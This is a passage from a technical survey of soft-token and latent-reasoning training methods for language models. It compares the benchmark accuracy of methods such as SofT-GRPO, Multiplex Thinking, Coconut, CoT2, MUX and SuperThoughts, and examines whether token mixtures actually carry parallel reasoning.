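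Jain and Rappazzo also test a version that mixes the most probable tokens using weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The update in this version raises the probability of a single token from the mixture and doesn't use the likelihood of the random weights, so it is only loosely a policy gradient.

Yue and colleagues avoid the question in hybrid reasoning policy optimization (HRPO). At every step the model samples an ordinary token, and a trainable gate blends its embedding with information from the hidden state. Training starts with inputs that are almost entirely token embeddings, and the gate can increase the hidden state's share as it learns. Sampling the token is the only random step, so the token's ordinary probability serves as the likelihood. Like Mixture of Inputs, HRPO combines a sampled token with a summary of the model's distribution, but it learns the proportions instead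 of using a fixed formula.

### Accuracy after Gaussian training

Butt et al. trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. The training sets were GSM8K, MATH and DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 harder problems. Each run had 4,000 updates, with 32 attempts at each of two problems per update, and the researchers limited the reasoning to 128 or 512 tokens. Soft and discrete training used the same number of updates and attempts, and the researchers describe the computational overhead of soft steps as minimal.

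They compared two kinds of noisy training. "Soft" training uses mixtures at temperature 0.5. "Fuzzy" training lowers the temperature to 0.0001, so the input is practically the embedding of the most probable token plus noise. The table shows average results on GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad problems. All models reason with ordinary tokens in these tests. The first number in each cell is pass@1 with greedy decoding, and the second is pass@32 with sampling at temperature 1.

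| Model and training data | Untrained | Discrete | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 42.4 / 77.0 | 40.4 / 68.6 | 45.6 / 78.6 | 46.5 / 80.4 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 42.4 / 77.0 | 50.6 / 74.9 | 49.9 / 77.3 | 46.8 / 78.6 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 42.4 / 77.0 | 50.8 / 75.2 | 48.3 / 78.5 | 47.9 / 77.3 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 48.9 / 77.0 | 35.1 / 52.3 | 48.8 / 79.1 | 48.4 / 79.7 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 18.3 / 75.4 | 57.5 / 80.6 | 56.6 / 81.1 | 54.0 / 80.2 |

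(The untrained Qwen score is low because the prompt format didn't suit the model.)

Soft training is about three to four points behind discrete training on pass@1 in all three comparisons that use MATH or DeepScaleR, though Butt et al. call the results broadly comparable. Soft training does better when the model trains only on GSM8K, because discrete training then hurts performance on harder problems. The most extreme case is Llama 8B, whose greedy score on MATH-500 fell from 44.4% to 20.2% after discrete training but was 44.7% after soft training.

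At pass@32, soft training leads in four of the five rows. On the Llama models, most of this lead exists because discrete training lowers pass@32 below the untrained level. Soft training raises it by only 0.3 to 3.4 points.

The researchers checked whether the models kept their other abilities with three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics: HellaSwag (everyday situations), ARC (school science) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). Accuracy hardly changed under any kind of training, but the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which rises when the model gives that answer less probability, did differ. For Llama 3B on ARC, it rose from 2.86 to 3.19 after discrete training on MATH, but only to 2.92 after soft training and 2.88 after fuzzy training. For Qwen on MMLU, it rose from 1.19 to 1.51 after discrete training, 1.33 after soft training and 1.21 after fuzzy training.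 Soft and fuzzy training therefore change the model's confidence less, but these results don't show that they preserve knowledge that discrete training destroys.

### Accuracy after Gumbel training

SofT-GRPO produced higher scores with the mixtures themselves. Zheng's team trained three models on DeepScaleR, with eight attempts per problem of up to 8,192 tokens each, and compared them with models trained by ordinary GRPO on the same data. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) later built on SofT-GRPO and tested its own method on two of the same models. The table gives pass@1 and pass@32, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GSM8K.

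| Training | Tokens in the test | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 58.1 / 83.2 | 25.8 / 56.3 | 73.6 / 88.1 |
| GRPO | Ordinary | 61.3 / 82.4 | 32.6 / 55.3 | 73.7 / 88.1 |
| GRPO | Soft | 60.3 / 83.3 | 32.6 / 57.3 | 73.8 / 88.0 |
| SofT-GRPO | Soft | 61.4 / 85.2 | 32.8 / 57.1 | 73.7 / 90.2 |
| Learned projector | Soft | 57.3 / 86.2 | 26.6 / 60.7 | – |

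SofT-GRPO scores a negligible 0.13 points higher than GRPO on ordinary tokens at pass@1, and 2.2 points higher at pass@32. About 86% of the pass@32 gain comes from solving nine more problems across the AIME and AMC sets. Zheng and colleagues checked the difference more carefully with 1,024 attempts per problem on the smallest model, and SofT-GRPO stayed ahead. Its lead was significant at pass@16 on AIME 2024 (p = 0.007) and pass@32 on AMC 2023 (p = 0.02), but not at pass@32 on AIME 2024 or pass@16 on AMC 2023 (both p = 0.13).

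In this comparison, SofT-GRPO took two to three times as long to train as ordinary GRPO, which could have made more attempts or updates with equal computing time. The tests also ran SofT-GRPO at temperature 1 and GRPO at 0.6, and the higher temperature alone could make the soft attempts more varied. On the smallest model, however, the researchers tried ordinary decoding at five temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4 and report that SofT-GRPO still did better.

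On Llama, GRPO raised the average solution length from 2,837 tokens to 5,254, while SofT-GRPO lowered it to 712 with almost the same pass@1. On both DeepSeek models, however, SofT-GRPO produced longer solutions than GRPO.

Zheng and colleagues also report large gains for SofT-GRPO over the Gaussian method of Butt et al. on Llama-3.2-3B trained with DeepScaleR, but they use the Gaussian-trained model's scores with noisy soft tokens. When that model uses ordinary tokens instead, its GSM8K scores rise from 75.5% to 77.9% at pass@1 and from 95.2% to 98.0% at pass@32, slightly above SofT-GRPO's 77.6% and 97.7%. On MATH-500, the same change narrows SofT-GRPO's lead from 5.9 to 2.5 points at pass@1 and from 5.5 to 2.8 at pass@32.

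Their noise ablation shows that pass@32 can be a poor guide to performance on single attempts. The smallest model, when trained with Dirichlet noise, scored 85.3% at pass@32, as good as with Gumbel noise, but its 56.8% at pass@1 was almost the same as before training. Gaussian noise, added to the probabilities and not to the embeddings, did worse on both measures.

### Replacing the vocabulary

Koriagin and colleagues question whether soft tokens need to be mixtures of vocabulary items at all. Computing probabilities for some 150,000 tokens at every step takes time, and it ties each reasoning state to existing words. They replace the vocabulary during reasoning with a smaller set of $K$ learned vectors. An encoder turns the final hidden state $h$ into $K$ scores, a softmax with Gumbel noise converts them into weights $y$, and a decoder adds up the learned vectors:

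$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_{\text{enc}}h), \qquad s = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} y.$$

Both matrices start as copies of the rows for the most common tokens in mathematical text, and then change during training. The likelihood uses SofT-GRPO's formula with $K$ terms. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, $K$ is 12,288, which reduces this part of each step from about 230 million multiplications to 38 million. The reasoning phase ends when the soft input points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the end-of-thinking marker. The model then writes its answer with the usual vocabulary.

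The learned projector has the best pass@32 on both models, but its pass@1 is close to the untrained level, about four to six points below SofT-GRPO. It also scores slightly lower than SofT-GRPO at pass@16, so it leads only with the largest number of attempts. The baseline scores are identical to those in Zheng's paper, but the two teams evidently calculated pass@k differently, because the projector's 56.0% at pass@32 on AIME 2025 can't come from a single set of 32 attempts at 30 problems. Part of the projector's lead may therefore come from this difference in calculation.

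Another drawback of the method is that a list of the largest components no longer gives a readable transcript once the learned vectors have moved away from the embeddings they started as.

### Accuracy with several sampled tokens

*Multiplex Thinking* reports clear gains at both pass@1 and pass@$k$ for large $k$. The researchers trained the same two DeepSeek models on DeepScaleR for 300 updates, with 128 problems per update, eight attempts at each problem and three sampled tokens per step. The discrete baseline had the same training setup. Sampling the extra tokens adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the distribution they are drawn from.

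On the 7-billion-parameter model, multiplex training beats discrete training on all six mathematics benchmarks. At pass@1024 on AIME 2025, the multiplex model reaches about 55%, while the discrete one levels off at around 40%. On the smaller model, the average lead at pass@1 is only 0.9 points.

All these runs had to finish within 4,096 tokens, which makes the scores hard to compare with those from other papers. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model solves 55.7% of AIME 2024 in Zheng's tests, where it uses 13,000 tokens on average. Here it solves 15.7%, presumably because many attempts reach the limit before finishing. Any change that shortens the reasoning can therefore raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. Raising the limit to 5,120 tokens increased the untrained discrete model's average from 35.8% to 39.6%, most of the way to the 40.5% that untrained multiplex reasoning achieved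 with 4,096.

Jain and Rappazzo tested a wider range of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, for 1,000 updates with either 5 or 10 attempts per problem. The table shows pass@1 for the runs with 10 attempts.

| Task | Discrete | Dirichlet weights | Two sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integration | 43.6 | 57.5 | 73.8 |
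| Family relationships | 43.2 | 47.0 | 55.7 |
| Graph colouring | 25.2 | 36.1 | 23.2 |
| Number sequences | 61.0 | 38.9 | 50.7 |
| Self-reference | 30.4 | 24.5 | 16.2 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44.9 | 47.2 | 48.1 |

The average combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. Without the integration task, the method with two sampled tokens leads by only 45.3 to 45.0. Jain and Rappazzo suspect that number sequences and self-reference puzzles require exact steps, which the extra uncertainty disrupts. On GSM8K and MATH-500, they found gains of only 1 to 2%.

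The scores for all three methods are also probably too high. The researchers tested each model every 50 updates on 100 held-out problems and reported the best result. With so few problems, a single test can easily be off by five points, and choosing the best of 20 tests favours lucky results. They also left out tasks on which neither mixtures nor ordinary tokens showed any learning.

### Exploration in training or mixtures at inference

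A soft-trained model could do better because noisy mixtures helped it discover good solutions during training, or because it learned to use a mixture's minor components. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by running the trained model on ordinary tokens. The gain should remain if it came from exploration during training and disappear if it depends on the minor components.

Butt et al. ran this test, and their soft-trained models did slightly better with ordinary tokens. Averaged over all five training runs and three benchmarks, greedy pass@1 was 48.7% with ordinary tokens and 47.6% with noiseless mixtures. Pass@32 was 79.2% with ordinary sampling and 75.9% with noisy mixtures. The pass@32 comparison is harder to interpret because the two methods add different amounts of randomness, but neither result is evidence that the models had learned to depend on minor components.

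Fuzzy training supports the same conclusion. Its inputs contain almost no minor components, yet its pass@32 is similar to that of soft training, averaging 78.9% against 79.2% over the five runs. It also preserves the model's confidence at least as well as soft training does on most of the tests outside mathematics. These models can therefore avoid the losses of discrete training without mixing tokens.

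The soft-trained models may stay varied simply because training has changed their distribution over ordinary tokens less, rather than because they explored better. Discrete training samples at temperature 1, so its updates lower the probability of unlikely tokens that spoil a solution, and the distribution narrows. Soft and fuzzy training never sample ordinary tokens at temperature 1, so they put less direct pressure on those unlikely tokens.

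Two other results fit this explanation. Butt et al. found that soft and fuzzy training left the entropy of the model's predictions close to its original level, while discrete training lowered it. Single sampled attempts also remained less reliable than after discrete training. Llama 3B averaged 42.1% on them after soft training on MATH, but 49.9% after discrete training. Testing the discrete-trained models at higher temperatures would show whether they can reach the same pass@32 with the same loss of single-attempt accuracy.

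Fuzzy training uses a temperature of 0.0001, so a small change in the logits barely changes the probabilities unless two tokens are nearly tied. The squared-distance formula therefore provides very little training signal at most reasoning steps. The models may learn mainly from the few steps with near-ties, or from the answer tokens, whose ordinary log-probabilities are also part of the objective. Training with each part of the objective alone would distinguish these possibilities.

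Zheng's team tested GRPO-trained models with both ordinary and soft tokens but tested SofT-GRPO models only with soft ones, so the decisive comparison, SofT-GRPO models with ordinary tokens, is missing. The settings suggest that the lower-weighted tokens in each mixture contribute little. With a Gumbel temperature of 0.1, about 89% of draws put more than 95% of the weight on one token, even when the model is split 75/25 between two candidates. SofT-GRPO works with these nearly discrete inputs, but training collapsed when the mixtures were made softer by raising the Gumbel temperature to 0.25 or removing the top-p filter.

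The near-discrete setting also weakens the researchers' explanation that SofT-GRPO explores better because it updates several tokens at each step. If the Gumbel temperature were so low that every input was an ordinary token, the formula would still adjust several tokens according to their noise. Averaged over the noise, these adjustments would equal the ordinary policy gradient for the chosen token, so they would only add randomness to training. SofT-GRPO also kept only the five most probable tokens during training, while the GRPO baseline sampled from the full vocabulary. A discrete run with the same filter would show how much that restriction matters. Butt et al. had already found that training with noise on the logits worked properly only when they restricted it to the top five tokens.

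*Multiplex Thinking* tests multiplex tokens on the untrained model as well as the trained one. The table shows average pass@1 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| | Ordinary tokens | Multiplex tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8 | 40.5 |
| After training with the same kind of tokens | 37.7 | 41.6 |

Training adds 2.0 points with ordinary tokens and 1.1 with multiplex tokens, which suggests that wider exploration did not make training more effective. The multiplex model's lead was larger before training than after, so its benefit at pass@1 comes from how the model generates text rather than from training. This is the opposite of what Butt et al. found.

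Even here, the minor components may not be responsible. Averaging several draws makes the most probable token dominate more often, as a lower temperature would. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ordinary sampling picks A 60% of the time. If three draws are averaged equally and ties go to the likelier token, A has the largest weight 76% of the time. With the probability weights used in the main experiments, this rises to 94%. The same calculation gives 92% for Jain and Rappazzo's method with two sampled tokens. A network that follows the top token would behave as if the sampling were much less random, which could avoid mistakes and shorten the text.

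This can't easily explain all the results. The two ways of weighting multiplex tokens produced almost identical scores (41.3 and 41.6), although they differ greatly in how often A leads. Less random sampling also usually hurts at large $k$, whereas the multiplex model was ahead at pass@1024. One could isolate the effect of the minor components by feeding back only the heaviest token of each multiplex mixture and leaving everything else unchanged.

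### Can training create parallel reasoning?

Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning alone can teach a model to reason along parallel paths. A reward can reinforce the use of the less probable tokens in a mixture only if they sometimes change the outcome. The team's measurements inside the network suggest that they rarely do, because the top token determines nearly everything. Reinforcement learning also rewards any route to the right answer, and the model can already follow a single good path.

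Several papers present evidence that trained models keep alternatives open. Zheng gives an example of a mixture in which "No" and "Yeah" had the largest weights. Jain and Rappazzo describe a partly trained model that gave weight to both "father" and "son" in a family-relationship problem. But their method puts two different tokens into every mixture, so the presence of a second token is weak evidence of what the model learned. The weights are more informative, though they show only that the model was uncertain about the next word.

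Jain and Rappazzo also measured how much the hidden states varied over a solution. They arranged the states in a matrix and computed the entropy of its eigenvalues, which is higher when the states spread over many directions. Models trained with mixtures generally had higher entropy than models trained with single tokens. However, the increase was unusually large on self-reference puzzles, where mixtures lowered accuracy, and they suggest that the model may have become confused. High entropy alone therefore can't distinguish parallel reasoning from noise.

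*Multiplex Thinking* reports that the average entropy of the model's predictions fell by 9.4% during discrete training, but by only 5.8% with two sampled tokens per step. It fell by more with three and six tokens (6.0% and 7.1%), whereas one might expect the decline to keep shrinking if each extra token gave the model another path to explore. The researchers also suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more than the smaller one because a larger network can better separate overlapping paths, but Backour's measurements on different models show larger networks preserving mixtures less well.

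Majority voting tests this more directly, since it should add little if a single soft run already combines many chains. After SofT-GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.4% on one attempt, 73.7% with a vote among 16 attempts and 75.5% with a vote among 32. Voting adds 12 to 14 points, so each run still leaves out most of what separate runs provide. Before this training, the same model using ordinary tokens scored 75.4% with a vote among 32, almost the same as the trained model's 75.5%.

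These results don't rule out a weaker effect, in which a trained model occasionally uses a second token for a step or two. Researchers could test for it by running Wu's experiment, which mixes two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, on the same model before and after soft training, and after discrete training as a control. If the second token's continuation appeared in the next prediction only after soft training, that would be good evidence against Wu's doubt.

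## Supervised training to make models use mixtures

Unlike reinforcement learning, supervised training can specify what each soft token should contain, and researchers have used it to give mixtures two different meanings. A mixture of "4" and "30" can represent alternatives for the next token, as in Soft Thinking, or a sequence in which "30" follows "4". A model that learns to extract a sequence from a mixture hasn't necessarily learned to explore alternatives.

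### Searching a graph with one vector

*Reasoning by Superposition* proves that even a two-layer transformer can, in principle, search in parallel. The task is to decide which nodes of a graph can be reached from a given starting node. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H, and the question is whether a path from A leads to F or H.

A written chain of thought follows one link at a time. If it goes to B first, it reaches a dead end at D and has to return to A before it can find C, E and F. In the construction, one vector represents all the nodes reached so far.

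| Step | Nodes in the vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F |

Two layers are enough because one can bring the start and end of each link together in a single place, and the other can compare the current vector with the starts of all links at once and add the ends of those that match. After three steps, the vector contains F but not H. The network needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two nodes. In experiments, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts did better on this task than a twelve-layer model with written thoughts.

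The proof is about hidden-state feedback. If every node had its own token, a mixture could represent the same set of nodes. But the softmax would have to divide the probability among all their tokens at every step, and small differences in the logits would make the weights uneven. A hidden state can also hold information that has no token, such as which nodes the search has already expanded.

### Supervision from several solutions at once

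CoT2, a method from Gozeten and colleagues, trains a model to reason with mixtures of token embeddings. The model's distribution at each step is trained to match the tokens that several solutions have at that step. In one task, the model gets a list of whole numbers and must find the smallest non-negative total it can make by adding or subtracting each of them. For 2, 3 and 4, the answer is 1, from 2 + 3 − 4.

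After the first number, the possible totals are 2 and −2. After the second, they are 5, 1, −1 and −5, so a target that covers all four routes gives each total a weight of 25%. A single chain has to choose one total. If it always stayed as close to zero as possible, it would choose 1 or −1. Its best final total would then be 3, because the route to the right answer passes through 5.

*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name and compared it with CoT2 and other methods on this task and a version of the Game of 24. In that version, the model has to say whether five small numbers can make 24 when combined from left to right by addition, subtraction or multiplication.

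| Method | Smallest total | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| Written reasoning | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Coconut | 92.8 | 78.6 |
| CoT2 | 98.9 | 85.0 |
| MUX | 99.6 | 88.7 |

CoT2 scores 14 points higher than written reasoning on the first task but less than one point higher on the second, which is within the variation between runs. Both tasks suit this kind of supervision unusually well, because a program can list every partial result and give the model all the alternatives at each step. Math datasets often contain only one solution per problem, and when they contain several, the solutions rarely reach comparable points at the same step.

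Embedding width limits how many alternatives one vector can carry. Suppose the embeddings have equal lengths and point in random directions in $d$ dimensions. In an equal mixture of $k$ tokens, each token in the mixture stands out from the random overlap of other tokens by about $\sqrt{d/k}$ standard deviations. For the eight possible totals after three numbers, this is 9.8 at a width of 768 but only 1.4 at a width of 16, where a network could easily mistake an absent token for a present one. Training can arrange the embeddings better than random directions do, but a narrow vector will still carry fewer alternatives than a wide one.

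### Fine-tuned models that skip the search

Coconut does well on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories that Hao and colleagues designed to require parallel exploration. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether this success depends on the latent steps, the hidden states that Coconut feeds back in place of written reasoning. They fine-tuned four small pretrained models, then removed the latent steps and compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers immediately after the question.

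| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Removing the latent steps lowered scores by at most one point. Even without them, the models did better than the same networks trained on written reasoning, so most of Coconut's advantage must come from something other than a search in its latent steps.

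Logit lens results suggest that the models take a shortcut instead of searching step by step. In the puzzle about Rex, a step-by-step search would give probability to "wug" and "zug" before it reached "blicket", but in the fine-tuned GPT-2 the final answer dominated from the first latent step. Rizvi-Martel's team concludes that the model works out the answer while it reads the question and then copies it through the latent steps. Coconut's training permits this because the loss covers only the text after the latent steps, so nothing requires those steps to contain the intermediate categories.

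Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles, with a 40-token vocabulary, gave very different results. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent steps and 13.8% without them. At intermediate steps, the correct next category had the highest probability, but other categories one link away also had substantial probability.

Part of the drop may reflect the training format rather than the loss of a search. In another set of three runs with the same dimensions, the average without latent steps was 30.9%. Both this and the earlier figure are below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, probably because the model had learned to predict the $i$-th node of the path after $i$ latent steps. Without any steps, it would tend to output a node near the start.

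This training also complicates the comparison with fine-tuned models. Rizvi-Martel's team suspects that pretraining or fine-tuning encourages shortcuts, but the two groups of models also had different training targets. After a given number of latent steps, the small models had to output just one node, whereas the fine-tuned models had to output the remaining steps and then the answer. Fine-tuning a pretrained model with the small models' targets would show how much of the difference comes from supervision.

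The removal test also removes whole latent steps, so it shows that the small models need those steps, but not that the less probable categories in them contribute anything. A more specific test would erase only those categories from the hidden state and check whether the model makes more mistakes.

### Width and the move to vocabulary mixtures

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also varied the shape of the small models while keeping them at about 15 million parameters.

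| Layers | Width | With latent steps | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

The deeper, narrower models were less accurate and made little use of their latent steps. At widths of 64 or less, adding layers hardly helped, and the best score was 68.3%. Crowding within the vector could explain the results for the narrowest models, but probably not for every model, because by the estimate above, eight equally weighted tokens would still stand out by more than six standard deviations at a width of 320. Deep networks may be harder to train through repeated latent steps, or their extra layers may make a partial shortcut easier to learn.

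The warning about shortcuts should apply equally to vocabulary mixtures, because the shortcut depends on what the loss rewards, not on the form of the feedback. The positive results carry over less well. The logit lens can make a hidden state look like a mixture of category names, but the next step receives the whole hidden state, including anything the vocabulary can't express. CoT2's result on the number task is better evidence about mixtures, but distinguishing a few partial totals is much easier than distinguishing lines of reasoning built from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

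### Mixtures of alternatives in larger models

*Soft Teacher Forcing* trains models on mixtures of alternatives without requiring them to search. It runs the model once over a correct written solution, records the model's prediction for every token, and blends each correct token with that prediction. If the correct token is "3" and the model gave "3", "4" and "5" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an equal blend has weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The model then trains on these blends as inputs, with the correct next token as the target. The proportions vary randomly from one update to the next, and most blends are either nearly all correct token or nearly all prediction.

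This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.1 to 4.1 points across seven models with up to 9 billion parameters, compared with standard training on the same solutions. Random noise in the embeddings added at most 0.9 points on the one model tested, so the model's own alternatives seem to matter. But these scores are for ordinary greedy decoding. The table shows how Gemma2-2B scored when it also received mixtures at inference.

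| Training | Ordinary tokens | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| With mixtures | 48.5 | 43.3 |

Training with mixtures improved reasoning with mixtures by 1.7 points, but it improved ordinary reasoning by 3.8, so the gap between them grew. Butt et al. also got their best results with ordinary tokens after reinforcement learning. The first comparison is slightly unfair to mixtures, because each training mixture came from a prediction based on correct text, whereas each mixture at inference builds on earlier mixtures. Still, training with mixtures probably helped by giving the model practice in handling plausible wrong tokens, rather than by teaching it to follow several paths.

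*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason with vocabulary mixtures at inference. The method divides a written solution into segments and inserts a placeholder after each one. An encoder, which starts as a copy of the model, computes a hidden state at each placeholder, converts it into a probability distribution over the vocabulary and averages the token embeddings with those weights. The model then learns to reproduce the remaining segments and the answer from the question and the mixtures so far, without access to the text of the earlier segments. In a second stage, it learns to produce the mixtures itself by matching the encoder's distributions.

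Deng's team reports higher accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks than fine-tuning on written solutions achieves, with reasoning chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. They also claim that the mixtures represent several reasoning paths, not just a compressed version of one. The training procedure doesn't directly encourage this, because each set of targets comes from a single written solution. A mixture only has to summarize that solution well enough for the model to continue it. The summary may include words that also occur in other solutions, even if the model has never explored those solutions.

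High entropy in these mixtures would also be weak evidence, because Deng and colleagues add Gumbel noise to the training targets. At their temperature of 1, the noise turns a 75/25 distribution into 68/32 on average. The model lowers its loss by matching that average, so it learns to produce more even mixtures than the encoder did. A causal test would remove the tokens that belong to an alternative solution and check whether the model then fails on problems where that alternative was better.

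### Successive tokens in one input

In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) present C-MTP, a method that replaces each group of two, three or four successive tokens in a written solution with the plain average of their embeddings. The model learns to predict all the tokens in the next group. At inference, it samples those tokens, averages their embeddings and continues, so it needs only a half, a third or a quarter as many steps. Yerram, He and Choi do not claim that these mixtures hold alternatives.

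Plain averages lose word order, since "10 − 3" and "3 − 10" produce the same vector. The model also predicts every token of a group from the same information, so it samples each one independently of the others. If "+ 3" and "− 2" are equally likely continuations, separate draws will produce a mismatched pair, such as "+ 2", at least half the time.

Yerram's team tested the method on increasingly realistic solutions and compared it with CODI, which feeds hidden states back into the model and trains it so that its state just before the answer resembles that of a model that has reasoned in text. The table gives Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K in the first two rows and on MATH in the last.

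| Training solutions | Average written length | Written reasoning | C-MTP, pairs | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 27 tokens | 61.9 | 53.3 | 53.0 |
| Short explanations | 70 tokens | 53.7 | 43.5 | 47.8 |
| Model-written solutions | 350 tokens | 23.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |

When solutions contained only equations, larger groups lowered C-MTP's accuracy further, to 46.5% with groups of three tokens and 40.7% with groups of four. On realistic solutions, both methods lost more than half of the accuracy of written reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost even more, falling from 52.8% to 14.2% with C-MTP and 14.5% with CODI. C-MTP's errors are easy to see because its groups are made of ordinary tokens. The surrounding words were usually right, but the model miscalculated, dropped signs or numbers, and wrote malformed expressions, especially where a group boundary fell inside an expression. Larger groups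 did much less harm on commonsense questions, where fewer tokens have to be exact.

*SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg and colleagues, 2026) packs pairs of tokens in a way that avoids both of C-MTP's weaknesses. A learned compressor treats the first and second tokens differently, so the combined vector can preserve their order but is no longer a plain weighted average of embeddings. The main network predicts the first token of the next pair, and a small added module then uses that token to predict the second. If the module's highest probability is below a threshold, the program rejects its prediction and the main network processes the first token alone.

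The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a threshold of 99.9%. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of reasoning steps in correct solutions.

| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 72.4 / 494 | 34.7 / 621 | 59.5 / 661 |
| Always pairs | 55.6 / 230 | 20.0 / 287 | 38.3 / 351 |
| Pairs or single tokens | 73.0 / 315 | 33.8 / 436 | 58.0 / 472 |

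Packing every pair of tokens lowers accuracy by 15 to 21 points. With the threshold, accuracy stays within two points of written reasoning, and correct solutions take about 30% fewer steps. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the same threshold lowers accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points. SuperThoughts therefore packs tokens only when the second one is almost certain, whereas Soft Thinking mixes tokens where the next token is uncertain.

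The threshold doesn't explain all of the difference from C-MTP. SuperThoughts keeps 77% of written reasoning's accuracy on MATH500 even when it always uses pairs, while C-MTP keeps 27% to 31% on MATH. The base models and training data differ, but preserving the order and letting the second prediction depend on the first probably both help.

MUX packs a whole step of a calculation into one latent vector. Its targets are mixtures in which the weights indicate position. By default, each weight is 0.9 times the one before it, so if every symbol is one token, the step "5+3=8" becomes

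$$0.24\,[5] + 0.22\,[+] + 0.20\,[3] + 0.18\,[=] + 0.16\,[8].$$

Here, a weight of 0.24 on "5" means that "5" comes first in the step, whereas in Soft Thinking it would mean that the model gives "5" a 24% probability. In "5+5=10", "5" gets 0.44, the sum of the weights for the first and third positions. No other set of positions has the same total, so a program can recover the whole step, including its order. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that this works whenever no two sets of positions have the same sum.

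The mixture is only a training target. The model feeds its raw hidden state back as input. The output matrix also converts that state into a distribution over the vocabulary, which the loss compares with the target. This direct supervision is meant to prevent the shortcut that Coconut's training allows. In the search tasks, the target is an equal mixture of all newly reached states, so the same method can combine successive tokens in one task and alternatives in another.

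With six latent steps, MUX scored 56.7% on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B after training on equations, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning. After training on explanations, MUX scored 50.3% and written reasoning 53.2%. Written reasoning took 2.4 times as many steps as MUX with equations and 5.9 times as many with explanations. MUX also matched or beat the other latent methods in all 32 combinations of model, training set and test set. However, all of these models trained on an expanded version of GSM8K in which, according to Yerram and colleagues, more than half of the problems reduce to 100 structures. MUX's published mathematics results don't include realistic solutions like those on which C-MTP and CODI failed.

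Order seems to matter less than the theory suggests. With equal weights, which lose the order, MUX still scored 54.2% on GSM8K, compared with 57.2% for the default weights in the same runs. C-MTP also uses equal weights and takes about six steps with groups of four, but it scored only 40.7% on the same base model and test. MUX benefits from an extra loss that trains it to imitate a model with written reasoning, and its groups follow the steps of the calculation. But the difference also suggests that feeding back the full hidden state preserves useful information that averaging embeddings loses.

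### Evidence that the components matter

The designs of C-MTP and SuperThoughts provide some evidence that supervised training can teach a network to use more than one component of an input, which pretrained models rarely do with Soft Thinking's mixtures. When the model packs a pair, its main network receives the two tokens only as one combined vector, so it must recover enough of both from that vector to continue a calculation correctly. (In SuperThoughts, the small additional module also receives the second token separately.) But these components are successive tokens that the model has already chosen, so using them doesn't require it to keep two hypotheses open.

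The evidence for MUX is less direct. When Suleymanzade and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model without mixture targets for any of its six latent steps, it scored 32.7%, close to the 30.9% of a model that answers without reasoning. With targets for all six, it scored 48.2%. The targets improve training, but the gain might not depend on the latent steps at inference, since fine-tuned Coconut models kept their gains when Rizvi-Martel's team removed those steps.

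Suleymanzade's team also measured how much attention MUX gives its latent steps while producing the answer. The latent steps received 0.63 times the attention that an even spread over all earlier positions would give them, compared with 0.54 for CODI. But attention doesn't show how much a position affects the answer. Removing the latent steps from the finished model would test this much more clearly.

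### Reading a trained mixture

In soft thinking without training, a transcript of the top tokens records nearly all of the model's input at most steps. Training that makes the lower-weighted tokens in each mixture useful makes this transcript less complete.

| Method | What the vector should contain | Can a reader recover it? | Are top tokens a fair record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT2 | Partial results of several solutions | Yes, from the weights | No, they show one branch |
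| *Soft Teacher Forcing* | The correct token and likely alternatives | Yes | Yes, inference uses ordinary tokens |
| Deng and colleagues | A summary of the solution so far | Only as a list of weighted words | No |
| C-MTP | Two to four successive tokens | Yes, the model samples them first | No, the record needs every token |
| SuperThoughts | One token or two successive ones | Yes, exactly | No, the record needs both tokens |
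| MUX | A calculation step or a set of search states | Partly | No |

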